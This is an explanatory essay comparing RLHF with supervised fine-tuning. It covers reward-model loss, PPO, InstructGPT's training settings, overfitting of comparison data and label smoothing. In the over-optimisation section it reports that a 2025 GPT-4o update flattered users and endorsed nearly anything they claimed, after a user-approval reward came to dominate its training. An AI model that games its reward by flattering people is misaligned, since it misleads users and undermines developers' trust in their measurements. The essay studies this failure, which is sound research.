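# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to carry out than supervised fine-tuning

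## The two training methods and what each one lets you check

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. This is a plausible continuation, since the text could be a list of quiz questions, but it doesn't answer the question.

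Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both turn a base model into a model that answers prompts. SFT shows the model example answers and trains it to reproduce them. RLHF collects people's judgements about which of two answers is better, fits a second model to those judgements, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In practice, developers run SFT first, because RLHF has to start from a model that can already answer in roughly the right format.

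RLHF became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but Lambert traces it to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions with InstructGPT, whose pipeline became the standard. Leading developers have since added further stages, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but they still use RLHF for qualities no program can check. RLHF is harder than SFT partly because, according to Lambert, it takes far more computing, data and time. Developers also have more trouble finding out whether it has worked, and that trouble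 begins with what each method measures during training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT dataset consists of prompts, each with an example answer that a person (or, nowadays, often another model) has written. Call the prompt x, the answer y and its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The language model, written π, gives each token of the example answer some probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of those probabilities, added up:

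loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token in an example answer adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the example answers more probable. Pretraining uses the same loss, except that in fine-tuning developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users will ask.

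Overfitting is easy to check for in supervised fine-tuning. The developer sets aside some of the examples before training and periodically computes the loss on them, using the same formula as in training. The loss measures the improbability the model assigns to an example answer. If training loss and held-out loss both fall, the model is learning something that applies to new prompts. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model has begun to memorise the training examples. The developer doesn't need a human judge for this check, because the held-out examples already contain the correct tokens.

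The held-out loss is a good measure of imitation, but not necessarily of quality. Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons for this. The loss doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for imitating every example in the set, including the bad ones. And during training the model predicts each token after a passage that somebody else wrote, whereas in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike anything in the training set. SFT therefore has its own gap between the loss and what people want, but it does provide a fixed target for every token and a second set of targets of the same kind to test against.

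### The reward model

RLHF starts from a different kind of record, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer a judge preferred. A large collection of these records is called preference data. Lambert illustrates the idea with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Nobody can say what the correct poem is, or the correct mark out of ten, but most readers can say which of the two they like better.

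The reward model has to turn these verdicts into numbers. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and a complete answer. The link between scores and verdicts comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has some hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, the formula becomes

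P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the verdict the judge actually reached:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B. This means it predicts a 73% probability that a judge will prefer A. If the label in the data agrees, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the judge preferred. The loss for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence. With a gap of three points, the predicted probability is 95%, and the loss is 0.05 if the label agrees and 3.05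 if it doesn't.

Even a perfect reward model has some loss. If 73 of every 100 judges would choose A, the correct gap between the two scores is one point, but the loss still averages about 0.58 over those judges because 27 of them disagree with the majority. Disagreement is common in this kind of data. Stiennon and colleagues report that when the researchers in the Reddit project compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take four percentage points (the match with the example is a coincidence).

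Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction and loss as scores of 102 and 101. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because the two answers in a comparison always share a prompt. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether an answer that scores 4 on one question is better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but this zero point is a convention and adds no information about how good those summaries are.

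An SFT example gives the right token at every position, but a comparison records only which answer was preferred, not the correct score for either one. The developer therefore can't measure how far off the reward model's score for an answer is. The developer can instead hold out some comparisons and compute either the loss on them or the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

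Fitting a reward model is itself supervised learning on labeled data, so a developer can catch plain overfitting the same way as in SFT, by checking whether performance on held-out comparisons gets worse. But this test only measures whether the reward model can order pairs of answers like the ones it has already seen, and the next stage of training is meant to produce different answers.

### The reinforcement-learning stage

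The language model in training now goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a whole answer. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the prompts x come from a dataset, the answers y come from the policy itself, and π₀ is the model from which training started, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and it equals the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that the policy generates. The developer chooses β, the price of moving.

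If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty with β at 0.1 lowers that answer's score by about 0.3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With β at 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.03, so the policy can move much further from the starting model to raise its score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on.

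The arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't affect the algorithm at this stage. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt raises the average reward for that prompt by ten under any policy, so the best policy stays the same. But the lack of a fixed zero point does make the reward model harder for a person to check.

Most of the RLHF studies that follow use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this maximisation. The policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It also limits the size of each change. With a 20% limit, for example, once a favoured token is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy generated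 the batch, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. After typically one to four such updates, the policy generates a new batch and the process repeats. This setup uses four large models (the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value function), whereas SFT needs one.

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from a model, scores them all and keeps the top one. The model's parameters don't change. Lambert notes that best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers much less than PPO does. Researchers often run it as a baseline to see what a reward model can do without the possible failures of a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

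PPO also lacks the simple check that SFT had. A developer can hold out some prompts and compare the policy's reward on them with its reward on the training prompts. This would reveal a policy that had only memorised good answers to the training prompts. But the same reward model scores both sets. If it gives too many points for long answers, reward will rise on both sets as answers get longer, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

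### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Overfitting means improving on the training examples while getting worse on held-out examples of the same task. For example, a reward model's accuracy might rise from 70% to 95% on its training comparisons over several passes, while falling from 68% to 63% on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is still a sound measure in this case, and checking it on held-out data reveals that the model has memorised particular verdicts.

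Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops rising and begins to fall. The score goes up on new prompts as much as on old ones, but it no longer tracks what people want. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert uses an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as his example. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun endorsing nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. By Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other signals. The new version did well in offline tests, and users preferred it in live comparisons. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

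Lambert concludes that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement and not of generalisation. That seems right about the policy, which has learned to get a high score and gets it everywhere, but less clearly right about the reward model. A reward model that orders the SFT model's answers correctly but misorders the stranger answers that PPO finds has failed to generalise in a fairly ordinary sense. Lambert's list of causes, taken from a 2023 talk by the researcher John Schulman, is consistent with this. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its comparisons, or the policy may have trained too hard against it. Overfitting in the reward model can thus contribute to over-optimisation by leaving more errors for the policy to find. But a reward model can show no sign of overfitting and still misorder the answers PPO finds, because the held-out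 comparisons used to test it contain only answers like the SFT model's.

### Three things to find out

A developer who runs RLHF has to check whether the reward model fits held-out comparisons. This is the easy part, because the data have already been collected. There is no reward model in SFT, but measuring held-out loss is a similar check, and it tests the model that people will actually use.

The held-out set can't show whether the reward model stays accurate on the answers the policy moves towards, because those answers did not exist when the judges made their comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues explain that most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from SFT models, and only some involved answers from models trained with PPO. The remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and fit the reward model again. Both OpenAI teams say their procedure can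 be repeated this way, but each round requires more paid human judgement, and the policy changes again afterwards. SFT doesn't have this problem, because its example answers are fixed before training begins and remain equally good or bad targets whatever the model generates.

SFT, like RLHF, leaves open whether the final policy is better, since a low held-out loss doesn't establish that people will like the answers. Stiennon and colleagues had people choose between the models' summaries and human-written ones, and Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on labellers' ratings of answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Both groups put their SFT models through human evaluation too. A bad result is harder to diagnose after RLHF. After SFT, the developer can check the examples and a handful of training settings, but after RLHF the fault may also lie in the comparisons,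 the reward model, the choice of β or the PPO code, and a poor final answer looks much the same whichever of them caused it. Best-of-N can narrow the search a little, because if picking the top-scoring answer from the SFT model already makes the answers worse, the problem arose before PPO. Some developers remove part of the problem by using a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

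## InstructGPT: sixteen passes over demonstrations, one over comparisons

InstructGPT is a convenient case for comparing the two methods because Ouyang and colleagues used both on the same kind of prompts and published the settings for each stage. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. They trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or full passes over the examples, even though the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) got worse after the first. They trained the reward model for only one epoch, because its validation loss also got worse after that.

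### Data and settings

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's web interface, and the contractors wrote the rest. The team split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Passes over the data | Updates to a 6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
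| SFT | 12,725 | An example answer to each prompt | 16 | about 6,400 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | 1 | about 520 |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing (the reward model scores the answers) | about 8, with new answers each time | about 4,000 |

The last column is calculated from the batch sizes. Each update used 32 demonstrations in SFT, 64 prompts with all their ranked answers in reward modelling, and 64 freshly generated answers in PPO. The reward model had the most prompts and by far the shortest training. Its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 0.000009, almost the same as the 0.00000965 used for SFT at this model size.

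The team started PPO from separate SFT models trained for two epochs, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in because this helped PPO later. The 16-epoch models served as the baseline for comparison with PPO. The team set β, the KL penalty coefficient, to 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best ratings to those with β around 0.01 or 0.02.

At 175 billion parameters, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement-learning stage took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second.) Both are small next to the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, but the second stage took about twelve times as much computing as the first. Part of the extra computing went toward repairing damage from plain PPO, which had made the models worse at several standard tests. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension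 test, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 when given no worked examples, the SFT model 57.7 and the PPO model 43.7. In experiments on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't undo the damage. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates worked better and brought the largest model back up to 59.9, but it roughly doubled the training time.

"InstructGPT" normally means this repaired version. Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, so the extra work had some benefit.

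### Why the team let SFT overfit

The SFT models began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, but Ouyang and colleagues found that training for more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. They searched over the number of epochs, as they did with the learning rate, and chose 16.

The loss can get worse while the answers get better because the loss measures the probability the model assigns to one particular wording. Suppose a held-out demonstration opens with "Certainly". After one epoch the model gives that word a probability of 5%, and after sixteen epochs only 1%, because training has made other openings more likely. The loss on that token rises from 3.0 to 4.6. But a person reading the model's own answer has no reason to mind if it opens some other way.

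The make-up of the validation set may have added to the mismatch. Of its 1,653 demonstrations, 1,550 answer prompts that contractors had written, whereas the main human evaluations used prompts from customers. A model could therefore get worse on contractors' prompts without getting worse on customers' prompts.

Sixteen epochs was not standard practice even at OpenAI. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), on an earlier project that trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, reports using one epoch for both the supervised models and the reward models. More recent results on SFT are mixed. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long worked solutions, comparing one pass over 51,200 solutions with 16 passes over 3,200 for the same number of updates. Although validation loss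 kept rising, the repeated small set raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 from 18% to 42% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 12% to 34% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These tests have correct answers, so the gain can't come from a judge's preferences. It does come partly from models finishing more of their answers. The Olmo3 models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before the length limit, compared with about 89% for those trained for 32 epochs. Too much repetition can also lower scores. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 29% across the tests after 8 epochs and 12% after 128.

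In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a much lower limit on useful epochs. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and used tasks from four of them. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further epochs didn't improve judged quality and made the models worse at following general instructions. A model had already revised each example until it passed the customer's own test, which made the examples uniform, so the models may have had less to gain from seeing them again. OpenAI's choice of 16 epochs therefore doesn't carry over to SFT in general, though it remains true that validation loss alone can't determine the number.

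### Why the reward model got one pass

Ouyang and colleagues report that reward-model training was quite sensitive to the number of epochs, and that more than one caused "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Unlike in SFT, they heeded the validation loss here and trained for only one epoch. They had good reason to, because PPO uses only the reward model's scores, and the validation loss measures how well those scores fit comparisons the model hasn't seen. In SFT, the loss measures how likely the model is to write what a particular contractor wrote, which it doesn't need to do.

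Labellers will see any strange behaviour an SFT model has learned when they read its answers, but a reward model's errors carry over into PPO training, which in this project used 256,000 of its scores with no person checking them.

The case for stopping at one epoch is still incomplete. A rising loss on comparisons need not mean that the reward model orders answers worse. It may order them just as well but with wider gaps between the scores, which increases the loss on the pairs it orders wrongly. Wider gaps matter to PPO, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, but a developer could correct for that by raising β. For SFT, the team compared the loss with human ratings and found that the two disagreed. For the reward model, they report only the loss, so the paper doesn't establish that training it for two or three epochs would have produced a worse InstructGPT. Later experiments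 on the one-epoch rule take up that question.

### Nine answers make 36 comparisons

The reward model could also overfit within a single epoch because of how the team collected its data. Labellers spend much of their time reading the material they judge. In the book project, reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and each comparison of two summaries took another 1.5, so the researchers usually asked for three comparisons per passage. Ouyang and colleagues went further and had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt.

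A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each of the nine answers appears in 8 pairs, once with every other answer.

At first the team split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted during a single pass. Suppose a labeller ranked answer A above eight others. Early in the epoch the reward model trains on the pair in which A beats B, and the update raises A's score. Many batches later it trains on A again, this time paired with C, and later still with D. By then it can predict the labeller's choice by recognising A, without having learned anything about what makes an answer good. A single epoch can therefore include as many as eight passes over each answer.

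The 36 verdicts also contain less information than 36 independent judgements would, because some verdicts follow from others. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must beat C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a complete ranking carries about 18.5 bits, roughly half of the 36 bits that 36 independent yes-or-no verdicts could carry. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* contains the same calculation for three summaries, where a ranking gives 2.58 bits and three independent comparisons could give 3.

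The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together as a single item in the training batch. For a prompt with nine answers, the loss becomes

loss = −(1/36) Σ log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where the sum runs over the 36 pairs. The score of answer A still appears in eight terms of the sum, but all eight contribute to the same update of the parameters. The model then moves on to other prompts and doesn't see A again. Dividing by the number of pairs also gives every prompt equal weight. In the shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine answers had six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, and so six times the influence.

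This arrangement also saves computation, nearly all of which goes into running the network over the answers rather than subtracting their scores. The network processes each of the nine texts once and reuses the scores in all 36 subtractions, whereas it would have to process 36 pairs of texts if the pairs were separate training items.

Ouyang and colleagues write that the change greatly improved validation accuracy and loss, but they give no figures. In the main text of the conference version, they mention only computational efficiency as the reason for it. The explanation based on repeated answers is plausible and fits the epoch result, but it rests on their description rather than a published comparison of the two arrangements. SFT would have a similar problem only if the dataset held many near-copies of the same demonstration. The book researchers briefly tried having one person write several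 summaries of the same passage, but stopped because they feared the summaries would be too alike.

### Large reward models were unstable, small ones were not

The team also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could potentially reach a lower validation loss than the 6-billion-parameter ones, but their training was less stable. The instability also mattered for PPO's value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model. The larger model would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The team therefore used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all three sizes.

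At that size, changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% gave similar results. It also made little difference whether the reward model started from plain GPT-3, an SFT model or a GPT-3 that the team had earlier fine-tuned on public language tasks. In preliminary experiments, the small reward models led to PPO policies as good as any others. These results are evidence against the claim that every part of RLHF is delicate. Apart from the number of epochs, the 6-billion-parameter reward model doesn't seem to have been harder to train than the SFT models, for which the team tried five to seven learning rates at each size.

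PPO was more sensitive to the learning rate. For the two smaller policies, the team tried learning rates from 0.00000255 up to ten times that value. Without the added pretraining text, every run with a learning rate above 0.00000805 diverged, meaning that training broke down. Adding the text made PPO less sensitive. For the largest policy, the team could try only two learning rates.

### Testing the reward model on new labellers

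A reward model might also learn the tastes of the particular people who ranked its training answers. To check for this, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training groups with an accuracy of 72.4%, give or take 0.4 points, and those of the unseen group with an accuracy of 69.6%, give or take 0.9. (An appendix to the paper attaches the two figures the other way round. That would mean the reward models did better on strangers, so it is probably a slip.)

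A loss of about three points is small. The model's 72.4% accuracy is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, but that rate doesn't determine the best accuracy a model could reach. If every comparison split the labellers 84 to 16, two of them picked at random would agree 73% of the time, while a model that always chose the majority's preference would be right 84% of the time. If the labellers were instead unanimous about some comparisons and evenly divided about the rest, the limit would be 73%.

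A separate set of contractors, who had contributed no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, also judged the finished models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers did. This suggests that the reward model and the policy hadn't just learned what 40 particular people liked, although the new contractors came from the same two hiring firms.

### The reward model chose the SFT checkpoints

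Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose among SFT checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points or from different runs. The reward model scored each checkpoint's answers to validation prompts, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest score. They found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did, but they don't say by how much.

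The team also used the reward model to choose the best checkpoints of two competing models that they had fine-tuned on public datasets. Two authors each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose the winner.

The reward model's success at this is unsurprising, because it had learned from the rankings of the same labellers who would later rate the finished models, and most of the answers they had ranked came from SFT models. Using its scores to select the SFT baseline also makes the comparison fairer to SFT, because PPO had to beat a model that the team had already chosen for its high reward.

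Validation loss can help in choosing SFT models. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with an AI judge's verdicts on 220 fine-tuned models. When the base model, task and fine-tuning method were held fixed, models with lower loss tended to be judged better, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). However, all the models had trained for a single epoch, and within each comparison they differed only in learning rate and batch size. The correlation therefore describes models that hadn't yet begun to memorise their examples, unlike the ones OpenAI was choosing among.

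To find out which SFT model people would like best without paying for human ratings of every checkpoint, the InstructGPT team needed comparisons and a reward model, which SFT is supposed to do without. This weakens the claim that SFT has its own reliable test while RLHF has to rely on an indirect one.

A faulty reward model can still do more harm in PPO than in SFT. If it picks the wrong SFT checkpoint from a short list, the loss in quality is only the gap between that checkpoint and the best one on the list. PPO isn't confined to a list, and keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. The team went back to human ratings, on a seven-point scale, to choose among finished PPO runs.

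## Why comparison data are easy to overfit, and when more passes are safe

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch because its validation loss rose after that, but they didn't investigate why. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) looked for the cause using a problem small enough to work out by hand. They replaced the language model with a short list of options, gave each option its own score, and simulated judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward model overfits even in this simple setting, so neither the size of the neural network nor the oddities of human judges can fully explain the overfitting.

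### One comparison that goes the wrong way

In an example with three options, option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers option 1 to either of the others with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the worse option with probability 0.27.

Across a thousand comparisons, the judges' mistakes don't distort the estimated score gap. Option 1 wins about 731 and loses about 269, so the gap that minimises the loss is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is the true gap. A wider gap would lower the loss on the 731 wins but raise it by more on the 269 defeats.

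Options 1 and 3 are compared only once, so there is no opposing verdict to balance the result. If the judge picks option 3, which has a 27% chance of happening, the loss on that record is −log sigmoid(r(3) − r(1)). This is 0.31 when option 3 scores one point higher and 0.00005 when it scores ten points higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

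A policy that picks the highest-scoring option will now pick option 3 and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The KL penalty only delays this. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives each option a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If β is 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, a ten-point lead makes option 3 about 22,000 times as probable as option 1.

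If the judge picks option 1 instead, the gap is still infinite but in the right direction, so the policy chooses correctly. The reward model is still overfitted, because it predicts that option 3 never wins when it wins 27% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which a fully fitted reward model can do arbitrarily worse than the true rewards. With probability at least 0.09, its expected loss on new comparisons exceeds theirs by any amount you choose. Each comparison in the problem has a 1 in n chance of being between options 1 and 3. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that it favours option 3 is at least 0.26, which multiply to give the 0.09. The policy that picks the top-scoring option loses the full point of reward with the same probability.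 With more options, more rare comparisons can go wrong, and the probability of a large loss rises towards 1.

More data can still help if each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, because the fitted scores then converge on the true ones as the dataset grows. The theorem concerns pairs that stay rare however large the dataset becomes. In preference data for language models, nearly every pair of answers is rare in this sense, because judges usually see it once. A real reward model has an advantage over a table of separate scores, since what it learns about clarity or accuracy in one answer carries over to others. But a network with billions of parameters can also fit a verdict by recognising the particular text, and it then loses most of this advantage.

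The example only partly explains what happens in the second epoch. As the loss on the single comparison shrinks, each update widens the gap by less. In the three-option table, each additional point takes roughly 2.7 times as many updates as the one before, so the gap would become infinite only if training never ended. A large network can presumably fit a single comparison much faster, but the theorem doesn't cover networks.

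### Why stopping early helps

Zhu and colleagues also show that if all the scores start at zero and training stops after one gradient step over the whole dataset, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

In the unlucky version of the example, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, including its loss to option 3, so its net score is 461. Option 2 has a net score of −462, and option 3, with its single win, has a net score of 1. The policy correctly picks option 1. An option that judges have rarely seen can't get far from zero in one step, whatever the verdicts were.

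These scores aren't accurate, though. Options 2 and 3 are equally good, yet option 2 scores far lower because it was compared with a better option a thousand times. The rule can also favour a mediocre option that won many comparisons over an excellent one that appeared in only a few. One gradient step also isn't the same as one epoch. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was updated about 520 times in its single pass. The result gives a reason why limited training protects against overfitting to rare comparisons, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to stop after one pass or three.

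### Softening the labels

Early stopping leaves the scores for common comparisons unfinished in order to protect the rare ones. Zhu and colleagues propose a method that is meant to avoid this trade-off, which they call iterative data smoothing. It changes the labels during training. Every recorded verdict starts with a label of 1, meaning that the judge certainly prefers the chosen answer. After each epoch, the label moves towards the reward model's own prediction:

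new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here s sets how fast the labels move, and the team used 0.7 in its experiments with language models. Suppose the reward model gives a recorded verdict a probability of 60% after the first epoch. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. If the model gives the verdict a probability of only 30%, the label drops to 0.51, which is nearly a tie. The loss for a label q and a predicted probability p is

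loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p equals q. With a label of 0.72 the best gap is 0.94 points, whereas with a label of 1 it was infinite.

In the three-option example, a thousand comparisons change the scores of options 1 and 2 quickly, so those scores settle near the truth before the labels have changed much. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 changes the scores slowly, so its label moves towards the model's prediction before the prediction has moved towards the label. In the team's analysis, which follows each pair's score gap separately, that prediction is still close to one half. The label therefore falls to one half, and the reward model treats the pair as a tie. This works only if s is in the right range relative to the learning rate. The developer also still has to stop training early, because the method's only resting point is where every label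 is one half and every pair is a tie.

The team tested the method on simulated choices among 10 or 20 options with 60 comparisons, and then on language models. For the language models, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to relabel Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They treated that model's scores as the true rewards and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged.

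They then used PPO to train a policy of 125 million parameters. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. For both methods they had picked the reward-model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping was not enough to prevent the policy from over-optimising the ordinary model. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training hardly reduced test accuracy and the two methods differed little in loss, but the resulting policies still differed significantly in true reward.

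These results are shown as plotted curves, and the experiment with 10 and 20 options used one random seed. The relabelled data also suit the method, because the simulated judge's mistakes are purely random, as the theory assumes. Human judges also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, and softening the labels won't remove an error that most labels share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias, as well as random variation, may contribute to overfitting.

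An older remedy subtracts a safety margin from the scores of options that judges have seldom compared. It has a theoretical guarantee if the scores stay within fixed limits. In the simulation that compared this remedy with smoothing, the scores had no limits, and the remedy overfitted as ordinary training did.

### A rising loss with unchanged accuracy

In the three-option example, the reward model ranks the options wrongly. Noisy labels can also cause the milder kind of overfitting that InstructGPT's results did not rule out, in which the loss gets worse but the ranking stays the same.

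The following calculation is an illustration and not a measurement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, this corresponds to the 84-to-16 split mentioned earlier, because p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726 when p, the probability that a labeller gives the majority's answer, is about 0.84. Now take three reward models and test each on new labels from these people:

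| Probability the model gives the majority's answer | Score gap | Average loss | Accuracy on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 84% (calibrated) | 1.7 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.75 | 84% |

The last model's loss is 0.84 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 4.6, and nearly all of it comes from the 16% of labels that go against the majority. The model picks the majority's answer every time, but its loss is higher than a coin flip's. This happens once its confidence rises above about 98.6%.

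Repeated passes can produce this kind of overconfidence. Once the reward model orders a training pair correctly, further training can reduce the loss on that pair only by widening the gap between the two answers' scores, and parameter changes that widen gaps on training pairs often widen them on new pairs too. This is harmless for best-of-N sampling, because stretching all the gaps equally doesn't change which answer scores highest. If the reward model misorders answers, however, best-of-N will pick worse ones.

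Real pairs vary in difficulty, and accuracy can fall. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, the test accuracy of the ordinarily trained models fell as loss rose on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Developers therefore need to track both accuracy and loss.

### What a reward model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation pair by pair. They used two collections of human preferences, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with 137,000, and trained a separate copy of the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 random subsets of each collection. Every pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the human verdict with the average from the models trained without it. A large difference means that the models had to see the verdict in training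 to predict it.

Verhoeven and her co-authors found that memorisation was strongest on pairs where people had a clear favourite. They call this "misallocated memorization", since memorisation might be expected mainly on the hard pairs, where general rules run out. The models predicted people's choices on the clear pairs with high probability after training on them, but when those pairs were new, the models predicted them little better than other unseen pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss may explain this, because widening the gap between the two responses' scores reliably reduces the training loss when the model already orders the pair correctly. For PRISM, the researchers had also built the strength of each user's preference into the loss, which would itself widen those gaps, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss had no such term.

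The models also learned features of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, answers came from 21 different chatbots, and which chatbots wrote the two answers strongly predicted how well the reward model did. In Community, a model's success depended on which recruitment wave the person judging came from. On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and whether an answer complied with the request. These cues failed on pairs in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal, so the models had to memorise those pairs.

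These are statistical associations, and five held-out runs per pair give only a rough estimate, but they help explain why a second pass can improve a reward model less than it improves SFT. A comparison supplies only one verdict, unlike an example answer, and a model may be able to predict that verdict from length, a particular chatbot's style or a single odd phrase. Once the model has found such a cue, seeing the pair again does little to correct it.

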